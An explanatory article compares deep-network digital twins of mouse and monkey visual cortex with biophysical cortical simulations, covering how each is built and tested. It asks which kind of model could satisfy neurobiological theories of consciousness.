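# Digital twins and biophysical simulations of cortex: which could satisfy a neurobiological theory of consciousness?

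## What are the two kinds of cortical model, and what is being asked of them?

The cerebral cortex is the layered sheet of nerve cells on the outside of the mammalian brain, and much of seeing, planning and remembering depends on it. Neuroscientists model pieces of it on computers in two ways. A digital twin is a deep neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, trained on recordings from a particular brain until it predicts how the recorded cells will respond to new stimuli. To build a biophysical simulation, researchers write equations for the voltages and currents of cells, connect many of these simulated cells by rules taken from anatomy, and compute how the network behaves.

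Some theories tie consciousness to a specific brain mechanism, such as feedback from one cortical area to another. If such a theory is right, it matters whether a computer model of cortex contains the mechanism or only reproduces the activity measured in a brain that does. Digital twins and biophysical simulations differ in this respect, which makes them a useful pair for testing such theories.

### Neurons and the routes between them

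A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower the voltage, and when it rises far enough the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels along its output fiber. The fiber ends in synapses, the contacts where a spike in one cell lets current into the next. Excitatory neurons make their targets more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely to. A neuron receives most of its input on its dendrites, the branches that spread from its cell body. The main excitatory cell of the cortex, the pyramidal neuron, has short basal dendrites around the cell body and one long apical dendrite that extends towards the brain's surface.

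Anatomists divide the cortex into six layers by depth and into areas by position and function. Signals from the eye pass through the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, and enter the primary visual area, V1, mostly at layer 4. They then continue to later visual areas through what are called feedforward connections. Feedback connections run from later areas back to earlier ones, and many of them end on apical dendrites.

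Even in layer 4 of mouse V1, where the feedforward signal from the eye arrives, only about one in six of an excitatory cell's synapses carries that signal. Arkhipov, Gouwens and colleagues (2018), in *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico*, estimated that such a cell receives about 6,000 synapses: 1,000 from the thalamus, 2,000 from excitatory neighbors in the same layer, 800 from inhibitory neighbors and 2,200 from other layers and brain regions. The figure for the thalamus rests on their own electron microscopy and the others largely on older counts in cats, so the proportions are rough.

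### What calcium imaging records

To train a twin, researchers need to record thousands of neurons at once, and in mouse visual cortex they usually do this by calcium imaging. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires. Researchers breed mice whose neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when calcium binds to it, set a glass window over the cortex, and scan the tissue with a laser microscope while the animal watches a screen. Software then estimates each neuron's activity from its brightness.

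Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice by this method and used part of the data to build the best-known twin of mouse visual cortex. Their microscope sampled each neuron 6.3 to 6.9 times a second, or roughly once every 150 milliseconds. They interpolated the values to about 30 a second to match the video frames, which smooths the record but adds no information.

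A recording like this misses a good deal of neural activity. A cell can fire several spikes between two passes of the laser, so their exact timing is lost. Voltage changes too small to cause a spike leave little or no trace. Each cell yields one signal, so an event confined to one dendrite does not show up separately. The mice made the glowing protein only in excitatory neurons, so inhibitory cells were not recorded, and the scans that covered several layers went no deeper than layer 5.

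Even the recorded cells' activity does not depend only on the stimulus. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, another calcium-imaging study of mouse V1, used 500 test pictures, each shown ten times. Of the 29,608 neurons recorded, 14,504 responded reliably enough for the analysis. The rest may have been noisy, badly placed for the microscope, or driven by something other than the pictures.

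### One film clip, two calculations

Arkhipov and colleagues showed their simulated patch of cortex three clips from the opening scene of Orson Welles's film *Touch of Evil*. Real mice had watched the same opening, according to *Scientists recreated part of the mouse brain on a computer* (2020), from the Allen Institute in Seattle, where the group built its models.

Each clip lasts four and a half seconds. The calculation begins with 9,000 filters that represent thalamic cells. Each filter converts changes in brightness in a small patch of the picture into a firing rate. Some filters respond to brightening, some to darkening, and the rest to either. A random process converts each rate into a train of spikes, which go to synapses on the layer 4 cells. Each spike lets a brief current into the receiving cell.

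The effect of an input depends on the shape of the receiving cell, so the program divides each of 10,000 detailed neurons into 100 to 200 compartments, short pieces with a single voltage each, and computes how current spreads among them over time. Another 35,000 much simpler cells surround the detailed ones so that the patch has no abrupt edge. If the voltage at the cell body rises far enough, the neuron fires and its spike travels to several hundred others, which may fire in turn. A neuron's activity is the list of times it fired. A second run of the same clip gives a somewhat different list, because the spikes from the thalamus are random, as are those in the drifting waves of background input that replace the rest of the brain.

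The twin can process the same clip because it accepts any video, although Wang and colleagues trained it on other footage. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) reports that this footage included action films such as *Mad Max*. Along with the frames, the network needs a mouse's gaze direction, running speed and pupil width. From these inputs it computes 512 visual features at each place in the picture, none of which corresponds to a cell. To predict one neuron's activity at a given frame, the twin takes the features at the spot to which that neuron responds, multiplies each by a weight learned from that neuron's own recordings, adds them up and passes the sum through an exponential function. The result is a single number, the neuron's expected activity at that frame.

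Each neuron in the twin therefore corresponds to one cell in one mouse, and an experimenter can check the prediction against that cell. The simulation's neurons are only typical cells, since Arkhipov and colleagues placed them at random and assigned their connections by probability. They therefore compared the model with mice using averages and distributions of how selective the cells were, how often they fired, and how strongly each cell's firing clustered in a few moments of a film. The twin is clearly better at matching an individual brain.

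Biophysical simulations represent the steps between the film and the predicted activity better than digital twins do. In a simulation, one neuron affects another through a synapse, and removing the synapse removes the effect. In a digital twin, the predicted neurons don't affect each other. The program computes each neuron's activity from a shared pool of features and doesn't use the result in any further computation.

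### What the outputs of a twin are

The outputs of a digital twin of visual cortex are the activities of neurons inside an animal, so an "input-output match" between the twin and the cortex is a match of internal activity. The twin has no behavior to match, because running and eye movement are among its inputs and the mice in the recordings had no task beyond watching the screen. This makes it different from the systems often considered in discussions of machine minds, which respond as a person would to the same inputs.

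A perfectly accurate twin would tell us more about the brain than a robot that behaved exactly like a mouse. Many internal mechanisms could produce a mouse's behavior, and most of them need not contain anything like the firing of V1, whereas an accurate twin has to predict that firing cell by cell for every film. But the predicted firing is only the twin's final output. In the animal, a neuron's spikes change what its neighbors do, what later areas receive and, through feedback, what the same neuron does a moment later. The twin's predicted firing has none of these effects.

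How much weight this difference should bear depends on the theory of consciousness one holds.

### The theories, and what it means to satisfy one

Five theories are the main candidates. Recurrent processing theory ties conscious perception to feedback signals from later to earlier stages of sensory cortex, which sustain an exchange between them. Global neuronal workspace theory ties it to a network of neurons with long-range connections that makes one piece of information available to many brain systems at once. Dendritic integration theory ties consciousness to the coupling between a pyramidal neuron's apical dendrite and its cell body. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is the information that a physical system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. According to biological naturalism, consciousness depends on properties of living matter,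 which a program does not acquire by modeling them.

Nobody has established any of the five theories. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, describe wide agreement that consciousness is a feature of the brain as a physical and chemical system, but no agreement on how the brain produces it. Changeux himself helped develop the workspace theory. Any verdict on a model therefore has to take the form "if this theory is true, then this model has, or lacks, what consciousness requires."

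A model satisfies a theory of consciousness if it has the property on which, according to the theory, consciousness depends. It matters whether that property is necessary, meaning there is no consciousness without it, or sufficient, meaning it guarantees consciousness. For example, Farisco and colleagues explain that under integrated information theory, a purely feedforward system cannot be conscious. A model without feedback loops would therefore fail this theory, but a model with them could still fall short in other ways, so loops are necessary but not sufficient.

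Evidence from human brains seldom settles which kind of condition a mechanism is. It can show that a mechanism accompanies consciousness in people, and perhaps that people lose consciousness when the mechanism stops, but this leaves open whether something built differently could be conscious without it. Farisco and colleagues use the brain's mechanisms as a benchmark for artificial consciousness but expressly do not claim that an artificial system would need them.

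A condition also has a grain, the level of detail at which it applies. "Feedback" might mean only that one area sends signals to an earlier one, which a network with a few large blocks could satisfy. A stricter reading might require particular neurons to excite particular others, and a still stricter one might require the returning signal to land on an apical dendrite and change how the cell body responds.

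Philosophers disagree about how much physical detail matters for consciousness. Farisco and colleagues report philosopher Rosa Cao's argument that complex, integrated functions, of which consciousness is a likely example, tightly constrain the physical structure beneath them, down to small details. They also allow that a higher-level description can sometimes capture everything relevant. A digital twin might therefore satisfy a theory that sets a coarse condition, but a model without dendrites cannot satisfy one that sets its condition at the level of dendrites, however well the model predicts.

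A model can predict or describe a property without having it, and the digital twin is an unusually clear example. Training gave Wang and colleagues a set of weights for each modeled neuron in one mouse, whose tissue other researchers had mapped with an electron microscope. Researchers could predict details of the shape of layer 4 neurons' dendrites from those weights alone. The twin therefore carries information about dendrites even though it has no dendrites itself.

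It is harder to tell whether the simulation has the dendrite's property or only describes it in great detail. Its compartments stand for dendrites, and what happens in one changes what happens in the next, but each compartment is a set of numbers in a computer's memory. Under integrated information theory, the simulation only describes the property. Farisco and colleagues quote the theory's position that "a digital simulation of the brain cannot be conscious", though a computer with physical neuron-like parts might be. Under a theory that depends only on the pattern of cause and effect among the simulated parts, the simulation could have the property.

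### Existing models and ideal ones

A model can also fail to satisfy a theory merely because it is unfinished, so an objection to an early model may not apply to a later one. The 2018 simulation of layer 4 has no feedback from other areas because it doesn't include them. In 2020 the Allen Institute published a simulation of all the layers of V1, with 230,000 neurons. Its *About the model* lists 17 classes of cell, while the earlier model had five. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, running on the supercomputer Fugaku.

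Existing models should be judged separately from an ideal model of each kind. The ideal simulation includes every cell type, synapse and current that matters, all with the right values. The ideal twin predicts the responses to every stimulus without error. Nobody is close to building either, but imagining them lets us distinguish failures inherent to a kind of model from those due to the current state of the work.

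A digital twin with no prediction error is guaranteed to match only what its recordings contain. It could reproduce every calcium signal from Wang and colleagues' mice perfectly and still give no inhibitory cells and no exact spike times. For a fair comparison with a simulation, an ideal twin would need data on the spikes of every neuron in the cortex and perhaps the voltage along every dendrite. Its outputs would then cover everything a simulation computes about those cells, but the steps it used to produce them could still be nothing like those in a brain.

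## How is a digital twin of visual cortex built, and how well does it predict?

Wang and colleagues built their twin in two steps. They first trained one large network on recordings from eight mice, so that it would learn visual features that neurons in many animals respond to. Then they froze the shared part of that network and, for each new mouse, fitted only the parts that differ from animal to animal. They did this because a network trained on one recording session has to learn everything about mouse vision from about an hour of data. Sessions are that short because mice lose attention and the microscope doesn't stay perfectly stable.

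The eight mice supplied more than 900 minutes of responses to natural films, recorded from about 66,000 neurons in V1 and five surrounding visual areas (LM, AL, RL, AM and PM). Four recordings sampled layers 2 to 5 where V1 meets LM, AL and RL. The other four covered all the visual cortex under the glass window, but at a single depth near the top. The twin's data on AM and PM therefore come only from upper-layer cells.

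### From the screen to one neuron's response

The network has four modules, called perspective, modulation, core and readout.

The perspective module computes where each part of the picture fell on the retina. The mouse's head stays still but its eyes move, so the same frame can land on different parts of the retina at different moments. A camera follows the pupil, and a small network converts the pupil's position into three angles of eye rotation. The program then traces a straight line from each point of a model retina to the monitor and takes the brightness where the line meets the screen. The module represents the retina's shape and the direction it faces, but none of its cells.

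The modulation module accounts for the animal's state, since neurons in visual cortex respond differently when a mouse runs or becomes alert. It passes running speed and pupil width through a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which keeps a list of numbers and updates it with each new input. A burst of running can therefore still affect the prediction just after the mouse has stopped.

Most of the network's capacity is in the core, which begins with a feedforward part. Each layer of this part slides small filters across the picture. A filter covers a patch of the image over only the current frame and a few earlier ones, so it can respond to the direction an edge is moving as well as to the edge itself. The layers are arranged in three blocks of two, and the network shrinks the picture after each block.

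The core's other part is recurrent. It contains several memory blocks, each a version of the LSTM that keeps a separate memory for every place in the picture. At each frame, a block receives the feedforward features, the numbers for the animal's state, and the outputs that it and the other blocks produced one frame earlier. From these it computes some new content, G, and three "gates", F, I and O, whose values lie between zero and one. It then updates its memory C and its output H:

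C(now) = F × C(one frame ago) + I × G

H(now) = O × tanh(C(now))

F sets how much of the old memory is kept, I sets how much new content is added, and O sets how much of the memory appears in the output. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. When F is close to 1 and I is close to 0, events from many frames ago still influence the prediction.

All of this recurrence happens before the program computes any neuron's activity. These loops affect what the network computes, whether or not a theory would count them as cortical feedback. In *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined a leading network with the same sequence of feedforward, recurrent and readout stages. They showed it simple test stimuli and recorded its artificial units as a physiologist would record cells. The stages organized the stimuli quite differently,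 and the recurrent stage was markedly more capable than the feedforward one because it separated the representations more.

The readout turns the core's output into the activity of one neuron by the weighted sum and exponential described earlier:

r = exp(h · w + b)

Here h is the set of features, w the neuron's weights, b a constant and r the predicted activity. The program must also learn where in the picture to take each neuron's features from. It reads from a window only two grid points wide, which suits neurons that respond to one small part of the visual field but makes the right position hard to find. During training, the program therefore picks the position at random from a bell-shaped distribution around its current estimate. The distribution narrows as training proceeds, until the position for each neuron is fixed.

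A year after the original paper, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that the network contains four versions of the modulation, core and readout modules, each with its own weights, and that the twin's prediction is the average of the four. The correction doesn't change the results, but it means that each neuron's predicted activity draws on four sets of artificial features rather than a single set.

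### Fitting the weights

To train the network, Wang and colleagues fed it pieces of film 70 frames long, or 2.33 seconds, together with the matching recordings of neurons and behavior. After every batch of five pieces, the program adjusted all the weights slightly in the direction that reduced the prediction error. It did this about 100,000 times. The measure of error, called the Poisson loss, is a sum over all neurons and frames of

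r − y × log(r)

where r is the predicted activity and y the recorded activity. For any given y, the expression is smallest when r equals y. It also penalizes the same error less when activity is high. If the recorded value is 2 and the network predicts 3, the loss rises by about 0.19 above its minimum, but if the recorded value is 20 and the network predicts 21, it rises by only about 0.02. This suits neurons, whose activity usually varies more from one presentation to the next when they fire strongly.

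The largest gains in accuracy came from more data. Replacing the model's loss function with ordinary squared error changed accuracy by 9.6 percent. Leaving out the correction for eye position lowered accuracy by 2.3 percent, and leaving out running and pupil width lowered it by 2.8 percent. Wang and colleagues also tried adding attention, the mechanism behind language models, to the recurrent blocks. With the full amount of data, the model predicted almost equally well with and without attention, so its accuracy doesn't depend on the exact form of the recurrence.

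For each of four new mice, with roughly 8,000 to 10,000 recorded neurons each, they kept the trained core fixed and fitted new perspective, modulation and readout modules. They repeated this with seven amounts of film, from 4 to 76 minutes. As a control, they trained networks of the same design in which every module, including the core, learned only from the new mouse. Any difference between the two sets of networks therefore comes from what the fixed core had learned from other animals.

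### How to score a prediction

Correlation is the usual measure of how well a prediction follows a recording. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated. But a neuron responds differently each time the animal sees the same film, so no prediction from the film alone can match every response. A low correlation might mean that the model is poor or that the neuron's responses vary a lot.

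Normalized correlation corrects for this. The researchers repeat some clips, average the recorded responses over the repeats, average the predictions in the same way, and compute the correlation between the two averages. They then divide it by an estimate of the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach with that neuron and that number of repeats:

normalized correlation = raw correlation / ceiling

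ceiling = √[ (N × A − S) / ((N − 1) × A) ]

N is the number of showings. A is the variance of the averaged response over the course of the film. S is the variance of the response on a single showing, averaged over the showings. If the neuron responded identically every time, A and S would be equal and the ceiling would be 1. If its activity were pure noise, averaging N showings would divide the variance by N, so S would equal N × A and the ceiling would be 0.

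Suppose an animal watches a clip ten times, and one neuron's responses give A = 4 and S = 31. The ceiling is √[(40 − 31) / 36] = √0.25 = 0.50. If the twin's prediction has a raw correlation of 0.30 with the neuron's averaged response, the normalized correlation is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

The share of variance that a prediction accounts for is the square of the correlation, so a score of 0.60 means this twin accounts for 36 percent of the variance in the part of the response that repeats from one showing to the next. The score excludes the part that doesn't repeat. In the example, the repeatable part has a variance of 1 and the rest a variance of 30, so even a perfect score of 1.0 would leave nearly all the variance in the neuron's response to single showings unpredicted.

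### New films and unfamiliar stimuli

With the shared core, Wang and colleagues' networks reached a median normalized correlation of 0.65 across neurons on films held back from training, using less than 30 minutes of data from every new mouse, compared with more than 60 minutes without the core. Even before they introduced the shared core, their design was 25 to 46 percent more accurate than Sinz and colleagues' 2018 model, the best earlier model of mouse responses to video, when both were trained and tested on the same three recordings. Accuracy in LM, RL and AL was similar to that in V1, although neurons in those areas respond to more complex features.

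Unfamiliar stimuli are a harder test because a network trained on natural films might rely on regularities in those films, such as the similar brightness that neighboring points usually have, and fail when a stimulus lacks them. Wang and colleagues trained only on natural films and tested on five other kinds of stimulus: still photographs, drifting striped patches (Gabors), flashing dots, moving noise, and fields of dots that stream in one direction or swirl. The shared core improved accuracy on all of them. On the striped patches, networks with the shared core reached a median accuracy above 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of natural film, while networks without it needed over an hour.

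The shared core also clearly improved predictions for the mouse with the electron-microscope map, whose recordings averaged only 42 minutes of usable film. Networks trained from scratch on single recordings reached medians from 0.48 to 0.65, while those using the shared core reached 0.58 to 0.76. This mouse's readout weights contain information about cell type, wiring and dendrites.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the twin reproduces the properties that physiologists traditionally measure. Many neurons in visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. The researchers measured this preferred angle in about 30,000 neurons from three mice, once in the animal and once in the twin, using stimuli that were not in the twin's training data. Among the 11 percent of neurons that were most selective for angle in the twin, the two measurements differed by a median of 4 degrees. In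 a wider group of 43 percent, the median difference was 7 degrees. This agreement is very close, but both comparisons left out more than half the neurons because their preference was too weak.

Squaring the normalized correlations gives a rough estimate of how much repeatable variance the twin explains. A score of 0.65 corresponds to 42 percent, 0.76 to 58 percent and 0.55 to 30 percent. The twin therefore leaves around half of the repeatable variance in a typical neuron's response to the film unexplained. Its accuracy is remarkable by the standards of the field, but still far from that of the ideal twin.

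### The contests, and what more data buys

Comparing twins is difficult when every laboratory tests on its own mice, so researchers set up the Sensorium competitions as a common test, in 2022 for still pictures and in 2023 for video. Xu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *AVM*, describe the 2022 data as recordings of V1 neurons in five mice viewing gray photographs. The training set had 5,000 pictures, and the test set had 100 others, each shown ten times. Their own model, like Wang and colleagues' twin, has a frozen core and small trainable parts that adapt it to an animal or a set of stimuli. The core is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and the adapted version improved on an earlier transformer by about 2 percent in correlation.

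The competitions rank entries by single-trial correlation, which is the correlation between the prediction and the response on each showing, without averaging or correcting for noise. These scores are therefore much lower than normalized correlations, and the two aren't directly comparable.

Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) assembled recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice in 323 sessions for OmniMouse, the largest twin of this family. The recordings contain over 150 billion individual measurements of neural activity. The network is again a transformer, and it cuts video, behavior and neural activity into short pieces. It was trained to fill in hidden pieces from the rest, using 119 patterns of hiding. The same trained network can therefore predict neural activity from video, from the previous second of activity, or from other neurons recorded at the same time.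 It can also infer the animal's gaze and running from neural activity.

With 80 million parameters, OmniMouse reached a single-trial correlation of 0.37 on the main test of the Sensorium 2022 contest, compared with 0.33 for the winning entry. On the 2023 main test it scored 0.33, compared with the winner's 0.29. It only matched the winner on the 2022 bonus track, at 0.45.

Other tasks show where the remaining variation might come from. The same network predicted the next second of neural activity from only the preceding second with a correlation of 0.25, which rose to 0.34 when the video was added. With the simultaneous activity of 256 other neurons as input, the correlation was 0.29 without the video and 0.37 with it. So a neuron's neighbors and its recent past both help to predict its activity. In a model driven by the video alone, some of this variation counts as noise, though in the animal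 it may reflect activity that the cortex generates internally. The improvement is still small. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14 percent of the variance on a single showing. Nobody knows how much of the other 86 percent is noise from the microscope, which no model of the brain should predict, and how much is neural activity that the twin fails to predict.

OmniMouse also provides evidence on whether more data will close the gap. Willeke and colleagues trained networks of three sizes on 8, 16, 32, 64 and 323 sessions and tested them all on the same seven mice. More data helped in every case. For example, the 5-million-parameter version improved from 0.25 to 0.32 at predicting activity from video and the preceding second when the number of sessions rose from 8 to 323. But enlarging the network stopped helping at about 80 million parameters, and a 300-million-parameter version did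 hardly any better. The reverse has been true of language models, where text has been so plentiful that progress came mainly from larger networks.

Willeke and colleagues conclude that the shortage of data is what limits such models. Training the 5-million-parameter network on forty times as many sessions raised its correlation by 0.07, and they call the further gains modest. They suggest that larger and richer datasets might bring sudden new abilities, as some researchers believe happened with language models, but their results don't yet show this. They also suspect that their films and patterns were not varied enough. If so, another few hundred sessions with similar stimuli would bring the ideal twin only a little closer, and experimenters will need to show the animals different stimuli and have them do more than run on a wheel.

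### Experiments on the twin, checked in the animal

A twin can process far more pictures than any mouse could watch, so it can be used to search for the picture that would excite a given neuron most. The search starts with an image of random noise. The program computes the neuron's predicted response, works out how a slight change to each pixel would alter that response, and adjusts all the pixels a little to increase it. It repeats this many times, with a limit on overall contrast so that the image can't raise the predicted response simply by being brighter. The result is called the neuron's most exciting input.

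The experimenters then show this image to the animal and compare the neuron's response with its responses to other pictures. Walker and colleagues did this in mice in 2019 and named the procedure an inception loop. The test is demanding because the optimized image usually resembles nothing in the training data. If the network had only memorized which photographs go with which responses, the image it produced would be unlikely to excite the real neuron. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in mice and macaque monkeys in which such images reliably drove strong responses.

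Karantzas and colleagues also searched for the images that would suppress a neuron most. They used twins of macaque V1 and V4. V4 is a later visual area whose neurons respond to curves, textures and colors. Besides optimizing images, they used the twins to predict responses to 1.2 million photographs and selected those with the highest and lowest predictions. Many neurons had an elevated baseline activity, which one kind of feature raised and another, equally specific kind lowered. This differs from the older view of neurons as feature detectors, in which a cell stays nearly silent until its one preferred feature appears.

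The evidence for the suppressing images is weaker than for the exciting ones. Karantzas and colleagues didn't show the optimized images to the monkeys. They looked instead at the 75 or 150 test pictures the monkeys had already seen. For neurons with a raised baseline, the picture with the lowest predicted response had produced a low response. They also passed the optimized images to separately trained networks, whose predictions agreed with those of the original networks. This rules out a quirk of one network, but all the networks were trained on the same recordings and could share an error.

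Optimizing pixels can also reconstruct what an animal saw. In *Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity*, Bauer et al. (2026) adjusted a video until an encoding model, a network of the same general type as a twin, predicted the activity recorded while a mouse watched a film. They reconstructed ten-second films this way, each from a single showing. The reconstructed pixels had a correlation of 0.57 with the real ones, compared with 0.24 in an earlier attempt with still pictures. The quality depended heavily on the number of neurons and on averaging over several models. To reconstruct films this well, the network must have captured much of what the neurons convey about them, even though it explains less than half of the variance in any one cell's activity.

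All these checks vary the pictures given to the model and compare the resulting responses. None of them changes something inside both the network and the cortex to see whether the effects agree.

### Monkeys, ferrets and human brain scans

The monkey twins differ from the mouse twins in what the researchers recorded and in how they obtained the core. Karantzas and colleagues recorded individual spikes with thin silicon probes, so a slow calcium signal no longer limited the timing. But this method gave them a much smaller sample, 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, from two monkeys for each area.

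For the core, they used networks that other researchers had trained to classify photographs. They adjusted the V1 core to fit the recordings, but left the V4 core unchanged and trained only the readouts. The features that the V4 twin uses to predict neurons therefore come from training on photo classification, not from brain recordings.

Karantzas and colleagues kept a neuron only if the correlation between its predicted and its averaged recorded response was above 0.4. In V1, 443 neurons (98 percent) passed, compared with only 205 (52 percent) in V4. They attributed the difference to the more complex preferences of V4 neurons and to missing context, such as what surrounded a picture and which picture came before it. Excluding poorly predicted neurons is sensible if the aim is to study what a neuron prefers, since a bad model would give a misleading answer. But their conclusions about V4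 then apply only to the half of the neurons that passed, and a twin of the whole area would be considerably less accurate than the published examples suggest. The threshold is also lenient, because a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 percent of the variance in the averaged response.

Researchers have begun to apply the approach outside vision. In *A low-dimensional, generalizable encoding manifold for auditory cortex*, Parida, Wingert and colleagues (2026) trained a shared network on 42 hours of natural sounds and the responses of more than 3,000 neurons in ferret auditory cortex.

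Experimenters can rarely record single neurons in people, so models of the human brain mostly predict the output of a scanner. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which take several seconds and reflect the combined activity of very many cells. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) is much faster, but it measures magnetic fields outside the head that large groups of neurons produce together. According to Willeke and colleagues, the closest human counterpart to OmniMouse is a 2025 model by d'Ascoli and colleagues that predicts fMRI responses from the pictures, speech and sound of a film.

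Models fitted to fMRI cover far more of the brain than the mouse twins do, including regions involved in language and thought, but they are much coarser. Even a perfect twin of this kind would reproduce only blood oxygen levels, which many different patterns of firing could produce. It would therefore match the brain at the level of small regions, not individual cells.

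## How is cortex simulated from cells and synapses, and how well is the result tested?

Researchers build a biophysical simulation starting from a patch of cell membrane. The membrane separates ions (charged particles) inside the cell from those outside, so it stores charge like a capacitor. Proteins called channels let some of the ions through. In a simulated cortex with millions of cells, the program computes how quickly charge builds up and leaks away at every patch.

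### One compartment

For a single compartment, the equation is

C dV/dt = −g(V − E) + I

V is the voltage across the membrane, and dV/dt is the rate at which it changes. C is the capacitance, which measures how much charge it takes to change V. The conductance g measures how easily current passes through the channels. E is the voltage at which the leak stops, and I is the current that enters from elsewhere. When V is above E, the leak term is negative and pulls V back down.

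Suppose C is 200 picofarads, g is 10 nanosiemens and E is −70 millivolts, and an experimenter injects a steady current I of 100 picoamperes. At first V equals E, so nothing leaks and the voltage climbs at I/C, or 0.5 millivolts per millisecond. After a rise of 5 millivolts, the leak carries away 10 nanosiemens × 5 millivolts = 50 picoamperes, half the injected current, so the voltage climbs half as fast. After a rise of 10 millivolts, which is I/g, the leak equals the injected current and the voltage stops at −60 millivolts.

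The ratio C/g, here 20 milliseconds, is called the time constant. The voltage covers 63 percent of its final rise in one time constant and 95 percent in three. The time constant also determines how long an input affects the voltage. After a brief pulse of current, 78 percent of the effect remains at 5 milliseconds, but less than 1 percent at 100.

The program computes all this in small time steps. If each step lasts 0.1 milliseconds, the voltage in the example rises by 0.05 millivolts in the first step. The program then recalculates the leak from the new voltage and takes the next step.

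### Channels, branches and synapses

A compartment with a constant conductance cannot fire. A spike requires channels that open when the voltage rises, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described in 1952 from experiments on the giant nerve fiber of the squid. In their equations, the sodium current into a compartment is

I(Na) = g(Na) × m³ × h × (E(Na) − V)

where g(Na) is the conductance with every sodium channel open and E(Na) is about +50 millivolts. The values of m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change with the voltage. When the voltage rises, m increases within a fraction of a millisecond. If it goes from 0.1 to 0.9, m³ goes from 0.001 to 0.729, and the conductance grows more than 700-fold. Sodium then flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more channels. A little later h falls, which shuts the sodium channels, while potassium channels open and bring the voltage back down.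 The spike follows from these equations, and nobody has to specify its shape.

Many simulations use a shortcut called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps the one-compartment equation and adds a rule that when V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. A neuron with a single voltage and no shape is called a point neuron.

Modelers represent a neuron's branches by joining many compartments. Each compartment receives an extra current from each neighbor, equal to the conductance between them times the difference in their voltages. A conductance of 20 nanosiemens and a difference of 5 millivolts produce a current of 100 picoamperes, the same as the experimenter injected in the earlier example. An input at the tip of a dendrite therefore reaches the cell body late and much weakened. Modelers choose how many compartments to use. A template model from the Jones CompNeuro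 Lab uses nine for a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, whereas the model of mouse motor cortex in *Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex* uses more than 700 for one type of layer 5 cell.

A synapse is a conductance that opens for a few milliseconds after a spike arrives. Its current is the conductance multiplied by the difference between the membrane voltage V and a fixed voltage, which is near 0 millivolts for excitatory synapses. An excitatory synapse that opens by 1 nanosiemens lets in 70 picoamperes when the dendrite is at −70 millivolts, but only 60 if other inputs have already raised the dendrite to −60 millivolts. Each synapse's effect therefore depends on what else is happening in the same stretch of dendrite at the time, and the readout of a digital twin has no equivalent of this dependence.

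To simulate the network, the program stores a list of each neuron's targets, with the strength, position and delay of every synapse. When a neuron fires, the program schedules an event at each target for when the spike would arrive.

### Where the numbers come from

To measure the properties of single cells, researchers inject currents into neurons in slices of living tissue, record how they fire, and trace their branches under a microscope. The Allen Institute's *Computational Modeling* describes neuron models optimized to reproduce the firing pattern and spike shape of individual cells. The optimizer has a lot of freedom. In one group of models, it set even the capacitance and the leak conductance, according to the Institute's technical description. It is a genetic algorithm, which starts from many sets of values, keeps those that fit best, varies them and repeats. Each model uses one capacitance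 and one leak conductance for the whole cell, although a real neuron's membrane may differ from branch to branch.

Many neurons in the network share the same cell model. *Building and simulating a biophysically detailed network model* (Billeh, Gratiy and colleagues, 2018) uses somewhat more than 100 models for about 51,000 detailed V1 cells, so each model appears several hundred times.

Modelers use statistics to set the connections between cells. *Towards multipurpose bio-realistic models of cortical circuits* (Arkhipov, Billeh and colleagues, 2020) takes the probability of a connection, its strength, its delay and the part of the dendrite it contacts from a survey of the literature. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) uses better data that have since appeared, with connection probabilities from electron microscopy and synaptic strengths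 from experiments that record several connected neurons at once. Some of these samples are still small. For example, the estimate of how many synapses a thalamic fiber makes in V1 comes from 43 reconstructed fibers, while the model has 17,400 thalamic units.

Data on the pathways between distant areas come from tracing experiments. Researchers inject one region with a virus that makes its neurons glow, then follow the fibers of those neurons through the brain. This shows how densely one area projects to another but not which cells contact each other, so the program has to choose the individual connections at random.

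Modelers tune synaptic strengths more heavily than any other values. Because excitatory neurons excite each other, a network can fire constantly if the strengths are slightly too high, or fall silent if they are slightly too low. Ito and colleagues describe the manual tuning of the 2020 V1 model as extremely time-consuming. A realistic level of firing in a tuned model therefore results partly from the tuning, and different settings can produce it.

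### The whole mouse cortex on Fugaku

Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented the whole-cortex simulation at SC25, a supercomputing conference, in November 2025. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the c
ells' properties and wiring plan came from two public Allen Institute collections, the Cell Types Database and the Connectivity Atlas.

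Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side of the project, told GeekWire that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of interacting compartments. With about 9 million neurons, the program must update well over a billion voltages at every step. Simulating one second of cortical activity took at most 32 seconds, which is very fast for a model this detailed. The motor cortex model in *Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex* has only about 10,000 neurons, and simulating one second took around two hours on a 64-node supercomputer. Kuriyama and colleagues, however, used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes.

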